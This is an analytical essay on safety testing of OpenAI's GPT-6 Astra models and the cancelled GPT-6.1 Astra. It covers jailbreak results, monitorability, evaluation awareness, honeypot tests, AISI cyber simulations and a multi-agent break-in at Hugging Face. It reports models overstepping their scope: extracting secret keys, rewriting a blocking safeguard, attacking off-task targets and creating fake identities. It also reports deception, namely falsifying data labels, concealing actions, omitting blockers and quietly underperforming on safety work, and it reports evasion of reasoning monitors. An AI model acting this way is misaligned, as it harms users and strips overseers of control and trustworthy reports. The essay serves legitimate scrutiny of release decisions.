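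Thirteen of the seventeen results are comparisons with Sol. OpenAI tests how the model responds to harmful requests partly to ensure that it "meets our safety bar", but reports how Astra compares with Sol, not how far Astra is from the bar. The absolute results do not determine whether to release the model either, because crossing a capability threshold only means that a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI published no rate of misbehaviour by the model itself above which it would have stopped the release.

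The size of an improvement can also depend on whether safeguards are on. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a computer-use test with tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. Without the protections that customers normally get, Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases, compared with 22% for Sol and 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. With Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands before they run, the rate was 1.8% for Astra and 4.3% for Sol. Astra therefore misbehaved about a ninth as often as Sol without Auto-review, but a little under half as often with it. Auto-review had already prevented much of the misbehaviour in Sol that better training prevented in Astra.

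### What Astra could do

A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it was supposed to use, then succeeded with a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on this version according to OpenAI's announcement and 31.5% according to a later appendix to the card, both far above Sol's 5.5%.

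The most convincing evidence came from tests on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's security experts monitored Astra for safety but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a browser, although the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

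Results from outside testing were a little less dramatic. The security lab Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* still concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

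The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's experts had tested a browser and an operating system. The company cautiously treated this strong but incomplete evidence as sufficient, and later evidence supports that choice. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra, with its safeguards off, had broken into a simulated company network that AISI had deliberately built without a route for an attacker.

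In biology, Astra exceeded OpenAI's warning level on three of the four tests for High. It scored 55.78% on virology troubleshooting, compared with a warning level of 31%, and 48.44% on fixing errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, compared with 36.4%. It exceeded the warning level on the third, the 60-question test described earlier, only when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. On the fourth, which concerns published procedures, it scored 41.36%, below the warning level of 54%. OpenAI already treated its recent models as High in biology, so this result required no new kind of safeguard.

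A Critical rating in biology would have been a much bigger problem for the release, because OpenAI was only beginning to prepare safeguards for that level. To check for it, OpenAI used four tests in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. Astra stayed below the warning level on all four. It came closest on a test where it scored 0.528 and the warning level was 0.600. On another test, it did slightly worse than Sol.

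These results are weaker than the cyber findings because they are negative. Three of the four tests were new, and OpenAI said it was difficult to set a warning level for each of them. It relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts. An older test that OpenAI was retiring had a more basic fault. A variable name in the test software included the phrase "single_true", which some versions of the model used to work out how many answers were correct.

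OpenAI also placed Astra below High in AI self-improvement. In one test, Astra found 32 of 41 real bugs (78%) in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to find. It also beat Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model, though OpenAI notes that this does not show an ability to design and run training at the largest scale. The card includes outside tests for biology and cyber but none for self-improvement, so this rating depends more than the others on OpenAI's own judgement.

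### The argument for release

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, and the system card together contain something close to a safety case for cyber risk. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Astra could cause severe harm in cyberspace, either because a malicious person uses it or because it takes unauthorised actions itself.
2. Refusals, monitors, account bans and restricted access will stop malicious users.
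3. Alignment training makes unauthorised actions unlikely, and monitors will detect and contain dangerous ones.
4. The safeguards therefore "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

Many of the categories in the table don't support any of these steps. Astra's results on health advice, factual errors and teen safety are good reasons to prefer it to Sol as a product, but they give almost no information about whether it would attack someone's network. The case for releasing a Critical model depends on a much smaller group of tests.

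### Stopping malicious users

For ordinary customers, the main protection is that Astra refuses advanced cyber work. One set of tasks involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that an attacker could use a flaw. Standard Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks, while Daybreak Blue, a version for approved defenders, completed 92%. Restricting access therefore has a large effect on people who ask openly.

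Attackers will disguise what they want, so OpenAI tested both models on a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks. With the outer safeguards off, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol 59%. The comparison is biased against Sol because OpenAI's attack programs had written the prompts to defeat earlier models, much as with the reused prompts in the GPT-4.5 tests. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes memorised defences a less likely explanation for Astra's result but does not remove the bias against Sol.

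Astra did worse than Sol on parts of another OpenAI test, which scores how safely a model handles cyber conversations and tasks, where 1 is entirely safe. Astra scored 0.970 on real chats, compared with Sol's 0.983, and also did slightly worse on one set of artificial tasks. It did better on a more realistic set, scoring 0.997 to Sol's 0.985. The differences are small and could be noise. Still, OpenAI's launch summary describes large gains in robustness without indicating that ordinary cyber chats showed no gain.

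Four private organisations tried to jailbreak Astra with its safeguards on and found no serious jailbreaks. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to give forbidden help and left its skills largely intact. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, testers had found six complete jailbreaks.

OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company then added protections against them. The automated attackers could see Astra's reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards, which no criminal would be able to do. One part of the search used an estimated 200,000 hours on specialised AI chips. The outsiders' failure therefore does not mean there was nothing to find, but the two results together suggest that serious jailbreaks had become difficult to find.

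In biology, OpenAI's own results were much more reassuring than those from SecureBio, an outside tester. Without its outer safeguards, Astra gave safe answers to 99.8% of the most severe requests in OpenAI's test. In SecureBio's test, which kept the safeguards on, Astra's refusal rate was 82.9%. The figures do not contradict each other, because the tests used different requests and SecureBio decided for itself which ones a model should refuse.

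### The simulation of 54,218 coding tasks

To estimate how often Astra would misbehave on its own, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given Codex. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, then had Astra and Sol each write a new last turn. A language model simulated the tools' responses, and a monitor graded each model's conduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 is misbehaviour that is part of a broader plan.

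Astra drew 34 level 3 flags (0.063% of tasks), and Sol drew 73 (0.135%). If the models were equally likely to draw a flag, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand comparisons. Astra also drew fewer minor flags, on 13.62% of tasks compared with 19.46% for Sol.

In most of the serious cases, a model went too far to finish a task. One user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Another user wanted to deploy emergency changes that nobody had reviewed. When a safeguard blocked this, Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and keys, a regression that the overall improvement hides.

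The monitor did not flag either model at level 4. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 54,218 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.0055%, or 55 per million similar tasks. That bound assumes that the monitor catches every level 4 case. If it missed half, the bound would be about 110 per million. Nobody can estimate its miss rate with much confidence because, according to OpenAI, it has only ever assigned level 4 by mistake or in artificial tests.

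The simulation also differs from much of the public's use of Astra, because it draws on OpenAI staff using Codex for legitimate work on their own company's systems. OpenAI accepts this and describes the simulation as most useful for judging the risk of internal use, not as a direct measure of safety outside the company. The simulation is also limited because it replaces only the last turn, so Astra could not influence the conversation up to that point.

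### Whether evaluation awareness explains the improvement

Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76%. This awareness may partly explain why Astra behaved better.

OpenAI replies that the improvement remained when it excluded every task in which either model voiced such a suspicion. On the remaining tasks, Astra received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks.

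This is a reasonable check, and voiced awareness probably explains little of the improvement. If Astra were as prone to misbehave as Sol, behaved perfectly whenever it voiced a suspicion, and voiced suspicions on otherwise typical tasks, those suspicions would account for only about 7 of the 39 missing flags.

The check cannot detect awareness that a model does not voice, which Heidari and colleagues found to be common in open models. Silent recognition of a few dozen of the most suspicious tasks would be enough to explain the whole improvement, because the two models differ by 39 flags in 54,218 tasks. Silent awareness may be concentrated in those tasks, since a task with an obvious opportunity to misbehave is also more likely to look like a test. If it were spread evenly, it would have to affect about 53% of all tasks to explain the improvement, which seems a lot.

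OpenAI also measured how realistic the simulation was. It showed Sol pairs of real and simulated work and asked which was real. Sol picked Astra's simulated version as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. The simulation was evidently fairly convincing, though Astra may be better than Sol at noticing the difference.

Awareness is a greater concern for OpenAI's most prominent alignment result. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the cyber test those models had been running, and planted a second answer in nearby infrastructure that a model had no permission to attack. According to the card, Sol mounted a substantial attack on this "honeypot" in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. (Sol's figure is 48% in the launch announcement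 and 59.6% in a later version of the test, while Astra's is zero in all of them.)

OpenAI did not train Astra on honeypots built for this test, but it did penalise cheating in other tasks, so the result is some evidence that the effect of those penalties carried over. However, the models reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor them far more often in the honeypot test than in the coding simulation. When Astra reasoned this way, it mostly considered whether the problem was deliberately impossible. OpenAI suggests treating results with this kind of reasoning much like results on a test that the model saw during training.

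### Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. The company released Astra anyway because the alignment results made it "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public".

Better alignment can, in principle, make up for weaker monitoring. In an invented example, one model misbehaves 100 times in a million tasks and its monitor catches 90% of the cases, missing 10. A second model misbehaves 50 times in a million tasks, and its monitor also misses 10 even though it catches only 80%.

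OpenAI's evidence of better alignment depends partly on monitoring. In the coding simulation, a monitor flagged misbehaviour, so a model that is harder to monitor could be flagged less often without behaving any better. For this to explain the whole improvement, the monitor would have to miss about 53% of Astra's serious misbehaviour while catching all of Sol's. A difference that large seems unlikely, especially for conspicuous acts such as deleting data, but a smaller one could explain part of the improvement.

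This problem affects the honeypot result less because an attack on the planted target is easy to verify, but evaluation awareness is more likely to affect it. The two results therefore partly support each other, since neither weakness fully explains both. They are not independent, though, because a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test could do well on both.

The comparison with Sol is also weak because OpenAI rated Sol as High in cyber and Astra as Critical, so each unauthorised action by Astra could do more damage. If the number of serious incidents halves but the average incident becomes three times as bad, total harm rises. Anthropic avoided this problem when it compared Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5, because Opus 5 was not the more capable model overall.

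OpenAI promised not to accept a further decline in monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it found new ways to demonstrate alignment. The promise could become a useful release criterion for later models, but OpenAI has not said what the limit is.

### What Apollo Research concluded in three days

Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read its reasoning for two of them. In one simulated research project, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. Sol had done so in 36 of 100. When the prompt explained what harm inaccurate data would cause, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. When asked follow-up questions after the earlier falsifications, it sometimes repeated false claims or withheld corrections.

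The fall from 36% to 0.17% is much larger than the halving in OpenAI's simulation, but Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment, because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested and there was so little time. Astra showed this awareness in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one of its higher reasoning settings, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at its highest setting.

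Automation let Apollo run one task 30,000 times in three days, so the measured rate is very precise. But Apollo apparently did not have time to build tests that Astra would be less likely to recognise, or to work out how far recognition had changed its behaviour.

OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and restarted its largest paused training run only on August 28, six days before the launch. It used the time mainly to strengthen and test safeguards. The company did not explain why it could not have given Apollo more of that time.

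### Attacks in the UK institute's simulations

In July 2026, AISI found that models had taken 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs of its own cyber evaluations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol took the other two in a single run. These incidents, and similar ones elsewhere, led AISI to develop a test in which a model faces a difficult cyber task, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. Language models simulated everything the tested model could reach.

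Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 simulations, or 12%. Its methods included submitting malicious code to simulated open-source projects and creating fake identities to deceive their developers. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the task in 2 of 500 simulations.

The size of that drop suggests that most of the attacks happened because Astra treated anything not expressly forbidden as allowed. OpenAI describes the same habit as a common cause of misbehaviour in coding. Customers can reduce the risk by writing clearer instructions, but many will not know which limits to state. In a subset of runs likely to provoke attacks, Astra considered the scope of the task every time and still often exceeded it, so the problem was not simply a failure to think about limits. It often asked the user for permission but sometimes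 went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

In both OpenAI's honeypot test and AISI's test, a model faced an extremely hard cyber problem and had a forbidden way to make progress. Astra used the forbidden method in none of OpenAI's runs and in 12% of AISI's. Both results can be correct, because the forbidden targets and the instructions differed. But a reader who saw only the honeypot result could easily have concluded that training had fixed the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in.

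Evaluation awareness also complicates AISI's findings, though here it may have made Astra look worse than it is. Astra frequently considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes noticed real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the 12% is much weaker evidence of danger. That conclusion would have to be reliable, however, and AISI points out that in real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking unauthorised actions.

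AISI published a fuller report on September 28. Its summary, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), reports that Astra carried out these attacks more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. The rate was 29.2% for Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026), and 6.3% for Sol, according to *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a summary by the German consultancy ctsd.

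The 29.2% rate is well above the 12% in OpenAI's card. The technical report *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) describes several changes AISI made after earlier testing to make the simulation more realistic. If these changes raised the rate, that would be evidence against the idea that Astra attacks only when it recognizes the simulation. But the two versions may have differed in other ways, such as which actions counted as an attack.

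OpenAI had listed better alignment than Sol among its main reasons for confidence in Astra, but on this behaviour Astra was worse than Sol, by a factor of more than four if ctsd's figure is right. OpenAI's card includes the 60 attacks in 499 simulations but no figure for Sol. AISI tested Astra before its release, though it is unclear whether OpenAI had the comparison with Sol by then.

AISI ran all these simulations with Astra's cyber safeguards off and thought the safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. Customers should therefore see it considerably less often. The risk is greater where people turn safeguards off, as evaluators routinely do. OpenAI believes the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation.

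AISI also placed Astra in a simulated AI company to see whether it would sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage, but warned that its tests covered a narrow range of behaviours. In November, OpenAI disclosed that Astra had quietly underperformed on some real safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*).

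### What OpenAI changed after the launch

On launch day, OpenAI's public summary presented the alignment results without mentioning evaluation awareness. The September 9 revision added a sentence to the card's version of the summary, pointing readers to the limits that evaluation awareness places on those results.

The revised alignment section also explains that OpenAI built two of the tests after training ended, so it could not have trained Astra to pass them. One was the test with the automated safety reviewer. In the other, Astra encountered warnings, such as a refusal of access, and tried to get around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI also now states that the honeypot test's two planted services provide only limited evidence about other tasks, and that a rate of zero does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

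No result changed, but a careful reader would draw a weaker conclusion from the revised text. OpenAI's staff could have understood these limits when they approved the release, because the limits follow from the design of the tests. But for six days, customers deciding whether to give Astra access to their own systems had the zero figure without the warning about how little it established.

On September 29, OpenAI also launched dots, agents that run continuously on Astra and handle work across a person's email, calendar and other tools. In one new test, OpenAI sent 500 emails, including 166 attacks, to each of 100 simulated agents. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 0.02% if each attack counts as an independent trial, but about 3% if each agent counts as a single trial.

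Another new test gave an agent a series of tasks with different limits. The agent often had to infer these limits from business records and earlier decisions. OpenAI found no severe violations, but it found moderate ones, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, in 8.6% of runs with seven tasks and 19.7% of runs with twelve. If the rate per task had been constant, the second figure would have been about 14%. The extra violations may be due to chance, or Astra may violate limits more often as it works through more tasks.

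## GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released

On September 28, 2026, the day before it launched dots, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of the model that dots run on. It had planned to release the model in October. According to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), internal tests had raised concerns about whether the model stayed within authorised limits and reported its actions accurately. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, although it was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at one kind of honest reporting.

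### Why OpenAI cancelled the launch

Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on keeping to the scope a user had authorised and one on reporting the actions it had taken. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), an article for the newsletter Transformer, paraphrases Jain as saying that the model was more prone to deception and more inclined to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task, and calls this "a potentially dangerous combination".

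The combination matters because the two rates multiply. In an invented example, an older model exceeds its authorisation in 2% of tasks and hides this from the user in 10% of those cases, which makes 2 hidden violations per 1,000 tasks. If a new model doubles both rates, each test shows a doubling, but hidden violations rise fourfold, to 8 per 1,000. A model that works for longer without help also gives people fewer chances to notice violations, so the improvement OpenAI wanted to sell would have made both faults more serious.

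None of these accounts gives a score for either evaluation, so outsiders don't know how much worse the model was, how many runs the comparison used, or how large a decline OpenAI would have tolerated. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined the two problems. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the information released did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

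OpenAI could probably have published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores without revealing any new methods. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, has sections on respecting warnings, respecting the automated safety reviewer, leaving the honeypot alone and not deceiving users. But developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, and nothing obliges them to write one for a model they reject. The public record therefore consists mostly of models that passed. Medical researchers have a similar problem when drug companies publish only their successful trials. Scores from a model that failed would be very useful for judging how well OpenAI's tests separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones.

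### Regression as a reason to block a launch

OpenAI did not let a large gain in capability make up for two bad results on alignment, and it apparently did not average those results with its other safety tests. The strength of this evidence depends on how GPT-6.1 Astra did on jailbreaks, health advice and the other categories, and those results are not public. If it improved on most of them, OpenAI treated bad results in two categories as nearly enough on their own to stop the launch. If it did badly on many, OpenAI might have stopped the launch even if it had averaged the results.

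With a rule against regressions, a company doesn't have to define a safe rate of misbehaviour, but the rule can produce false alarms. GPT-6 Astra's card reported thirteen categories mainly as comparisons with the previous model. If a new model were exactly as safe as the old one in thirteen independent categories, and each comparison had a 5% chance of wrongly showing a regression, about 14% of launches would show at least two regressions. If the company had picked two categories in advance, the chance of a false alarm in both would be only 0.25%. OpenAI's decision was therefore much better founded if it had settled beforehand that these two tests could block a release, but it has not said publicly whether it had.

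The rule also treats the older model as acceptable. On the day of the cancellation, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Jackson, Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, found this concerning partly because the model attacked targets that "it stated were real". OpenAI thus withheld one model for overstepping more than GPT-6 Astra but kept selling GPT-6 Astra, which had itself overstepped more than earlier models in an outside test. The two decisions can be consistent, since different tests measure different kinds of overstepping and OpenAI could rely on safeguards that the institute had switched off. But being no worse than GPT-6 Astra is not a demanding standard for this behaviour.

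### The cost of cancelling and the suspicion of publicity

The announcement came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, and Jackson thought the timing would hurt. Some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was a real but limited setback for OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and OpenAI had launched two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. It also had dots to present at the conference. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17, about two and a half to seven weeks after OpenAI had intended to release a new top model, depending on the planned date in October. That delay is roughly comparable to Anthropic's six-week delay in training. If OpenAI had always planned to release GPT-6.2 in November, it lost one intermediate product and perhaps very little time.

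Jackson expected people to claim that OpenAI was scrapping the launch to excite investors and the public. He accepts that dramatic statements by AI executives have made their products seem more powerful. But he thinks many people in the industry sincerely believe in the dangers, and he points to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. The faults OpenAI disclosed also make a publicity stunt less likely. A company that wanted to advertise its model's power would more likely say it was too capable to release. OpenAI instead told customers that its next agent exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done, which are flaws in a product meant to work unsupervised.

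OpenAI did have a reputation to repair. Its agents had gained access to Australian government medical data, and according to Jackson the company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks. A public show of restraint was useful to OpenAI, but it would have been useful whether or not the safety concern was sincere. Its publicity value is therefore little evidence either way, and the scores would be much better evidence.

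### Whether a private company should decide

Jackson thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. He bases this partly on OpenAI's record of failing to contain its models and to disclose incidents. His broader argument applies to any developer, since each has a financial reason to want the best model on the market. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, Anthropic might take advantage of a delay, and companies further behind, such as Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, have strong reasons to ignore safety concerns and catch up. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

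Jackson is worried that a company will release a model it should have held back. A reader replied under the article that only OpenAI could decide not to release the model, because OpenAI had created it. A company would keep that power under a government veto, since nobody proposes forcing companies to launch products, but the government could also block a release. A veto would have changed nothing for GPT-6.1 Astra, though it might have mattered for the models released before and after it.

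A more practical objection is that a regulator might have missed the problem. OpenAI found the two regressions with its own tests, using access that outsiders rarely get. Outside testers had only a short time with GPT-6 Astra, and an agency with a few days and a legal deadline might have approved its successor. The agency would also need a standard for how much overstepping is too much. OpenAI has not published one and may not have one.

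Barez, who welcomed the cancellation, asked for independent oversight and a way to determine how the company had reached its decision. A reviewer with access to the results could at least establish how large the regressions were and whether OpenAI had set its criterion before seeing them. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits, but did not see slowing AI development as the goal. Baronchelli found it peculiar that people were debating the decision at all, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is partly fair, but regulators have standard tests for brakes that carmakers do not write alone.

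### What changed with GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI said publicly that it would keep using GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults that had stopped the release. A base model is what pre-training produces, before later training shapes its behavior. GPT-6.2 Astra is the obvious candidate for one of these versions, but OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed that it uses the same base model.

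If it does, OpenAI tried to correct the faults through later training and safeguards instead of starting again. Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause, so a developer needs evidence that the improvement holds beyond that test. Tests built after training would provide some of that evidence, and OpenAI had built such tests for parts of GPT-6 Astra's evaluation.

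OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which also covers the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, on launch day. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through its main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those that test a model as an agent. These results are the closest available evidence on whether GPT-6.2 Astra exceeds its authorisation, and they suggest that OpenAI removed most or all of that regression.

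The new models did worse than GPT-6 Astra on honest reporting. They were more likely to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. The card's "Blocker Deception" section presumably covers this behaviour. For example, an agent might tell the user that it had finished repairing a program without mentioning that it had been unable to run the tests. This may be a milder fault than concealing an unauthorised action, but it is in the same broad area as one of the two failures that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

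The table compares how OpenAI responded to regressions between August and November 2026.

| Model | What got worse | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, August update | Answers on a self-harm test | Released it, citing trials with users |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ease of monitoring | Released it, citing better alignment |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Keeping within authorised limits and reporting actions | Cancelled it |
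| GPT-6.2 Astra | Resistance to jailbreaks | Changed when it refuses high-risk requests, then released it |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mentioning known obstacles | Released it and disclosed the result |

A regression alone evidently does not block a release. OpenAI may have considered the decline in GPT-6.2 Astra's reporting small, or less dangerous because the model did not also become worse at keeping to its authorised scope. Either reason would be sensible. In the invented example above, doubling only the rate of concealment would produce 4 hidden violations per 1,000 tasks instead of 8. But the cancelled model's scores are not public, so outsiders cannot compare the two Astra models to see how much regression OpenAI would accept.

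Commercial pressure is another possible explanation, because cancelling a second flagship model in a row would have been much more expensive than cancelling one. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra at 80% of its predecessor's price, matching the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and that the OpenAI model scored slightly lower on various benchmarks. OpenAI was clearly competing closely for the same customers. There is no direct evidence that commercial pressure affected the safety decision.

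### How OpenAI justified the release

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, the same levels as GPT-6 Astra. It also rated the model High in AI self-improvement, a level none of its previously released models had reached. OpenAI justified the release by saying that it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet" and tightened its internal security against malicious people and unauthorised actions by the models. It warned that the cyber safeguards might interfere with some legitimate security research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

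These measures mostly address misuse. To assess the model's own conduct, OpenAI relied heavily on the comparison with GPT-6 Astra. Two other findings weaken that comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores are bad news here, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the real challenge to grow as models improve. A simple calculation supports the first expectation. Suppose two models each misbehave in 1% of test tasks and behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. If the older model recognises 10% of the tests and the newer one 30%, they misbehave in about 1.1% and 1.4% of the tasks they do not recognise as tests. The newer model's rate is nearly 30% higher, despite the equal scores. The size of this effect in the real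 models is unknown, and recognising a test can also make a model behave worse.

With GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI promised not to let monitoring decline further "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment. An early test of that promise came eleven weeks later, when it released a model that was harder to monitor in at least some respects. OpenAI may well have stayed within its limit, but it has never published what the limit is. Mowshowitz sees no sign of a plan to reverse the trend and expects such monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most. He accepts that, for now, monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions could catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

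### The December cyber test

Two weeks after the launch, an outside test confirmed how capable the model was. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's earlier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke in without human help on every completed run, which GPT-5.6 Sol never did on any run.

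GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). If the runs were independent, its true success rate under these conditions is very likely above 78%, since a model with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

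The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model more initial access than the testers intended. A real company might notice an intruder within five hours and shut it out. The result therefore does not show that an ordinary customer could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a company's network.

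The test result does support OpenAI's decision to treat both models as Critical. The models found routes that the institute's staff had not built into the test, which is close to what the Critical level describes. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the setup error cannot explain the difference between its results and those of the Astra models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

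The test makes the reliability of the safeguards, which it did not measure, more important to the release decision. Someone who got past them, or stole the model, might be able to carry out an attack of this kind cheaply. However, the developer's own staff have the easiest access to a model without safeguards.

### Why cancelling a release does not end the risk

OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra but kept its base model for further development. It is unclear how much OpenAI's staff still use the finished version. A developer can use an unreleased model to work on the company's own code, conduct research, or help train the model's successor.

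METR described the general problem in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), arguing that a powerful model can cause harm as soon as it exists. Outsiders might steal it, insiders might misuse it, and it might act against its developer's wishes while staff are using it. Safety policies at the time concentrated on tests shortly before release, when a company may already have been exposed to these dangers for months. METR therefore wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier, forecast them before training, secure models while they are still internal, and be more open about what they are building.

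Testing a model can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, had been communicating on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation was scoring them. No customer was involved, so no decision about whom to sell the model to could have prevented the attack.

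The incident also shows a limit of the single-agent tests behind most release decisions. Baronchelli points out that these tests do not always predict how a group will behave, because the size of the group can change the outcome. A low rate of overstepping by one agent would be weak evidence that 1,200 agents that can share discoveries would rarely overstep.

Internal use has advantages over release. The company knows who the users are, can watch everything the model does and can switch it off. It also has to run a faulty model to understand the fault, and Baronchelli favoured continuing such research while slowing deployment. But the two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra are a particular problem inside an AI company, where the staff supervising an agent rely partly on its own account of what it did.

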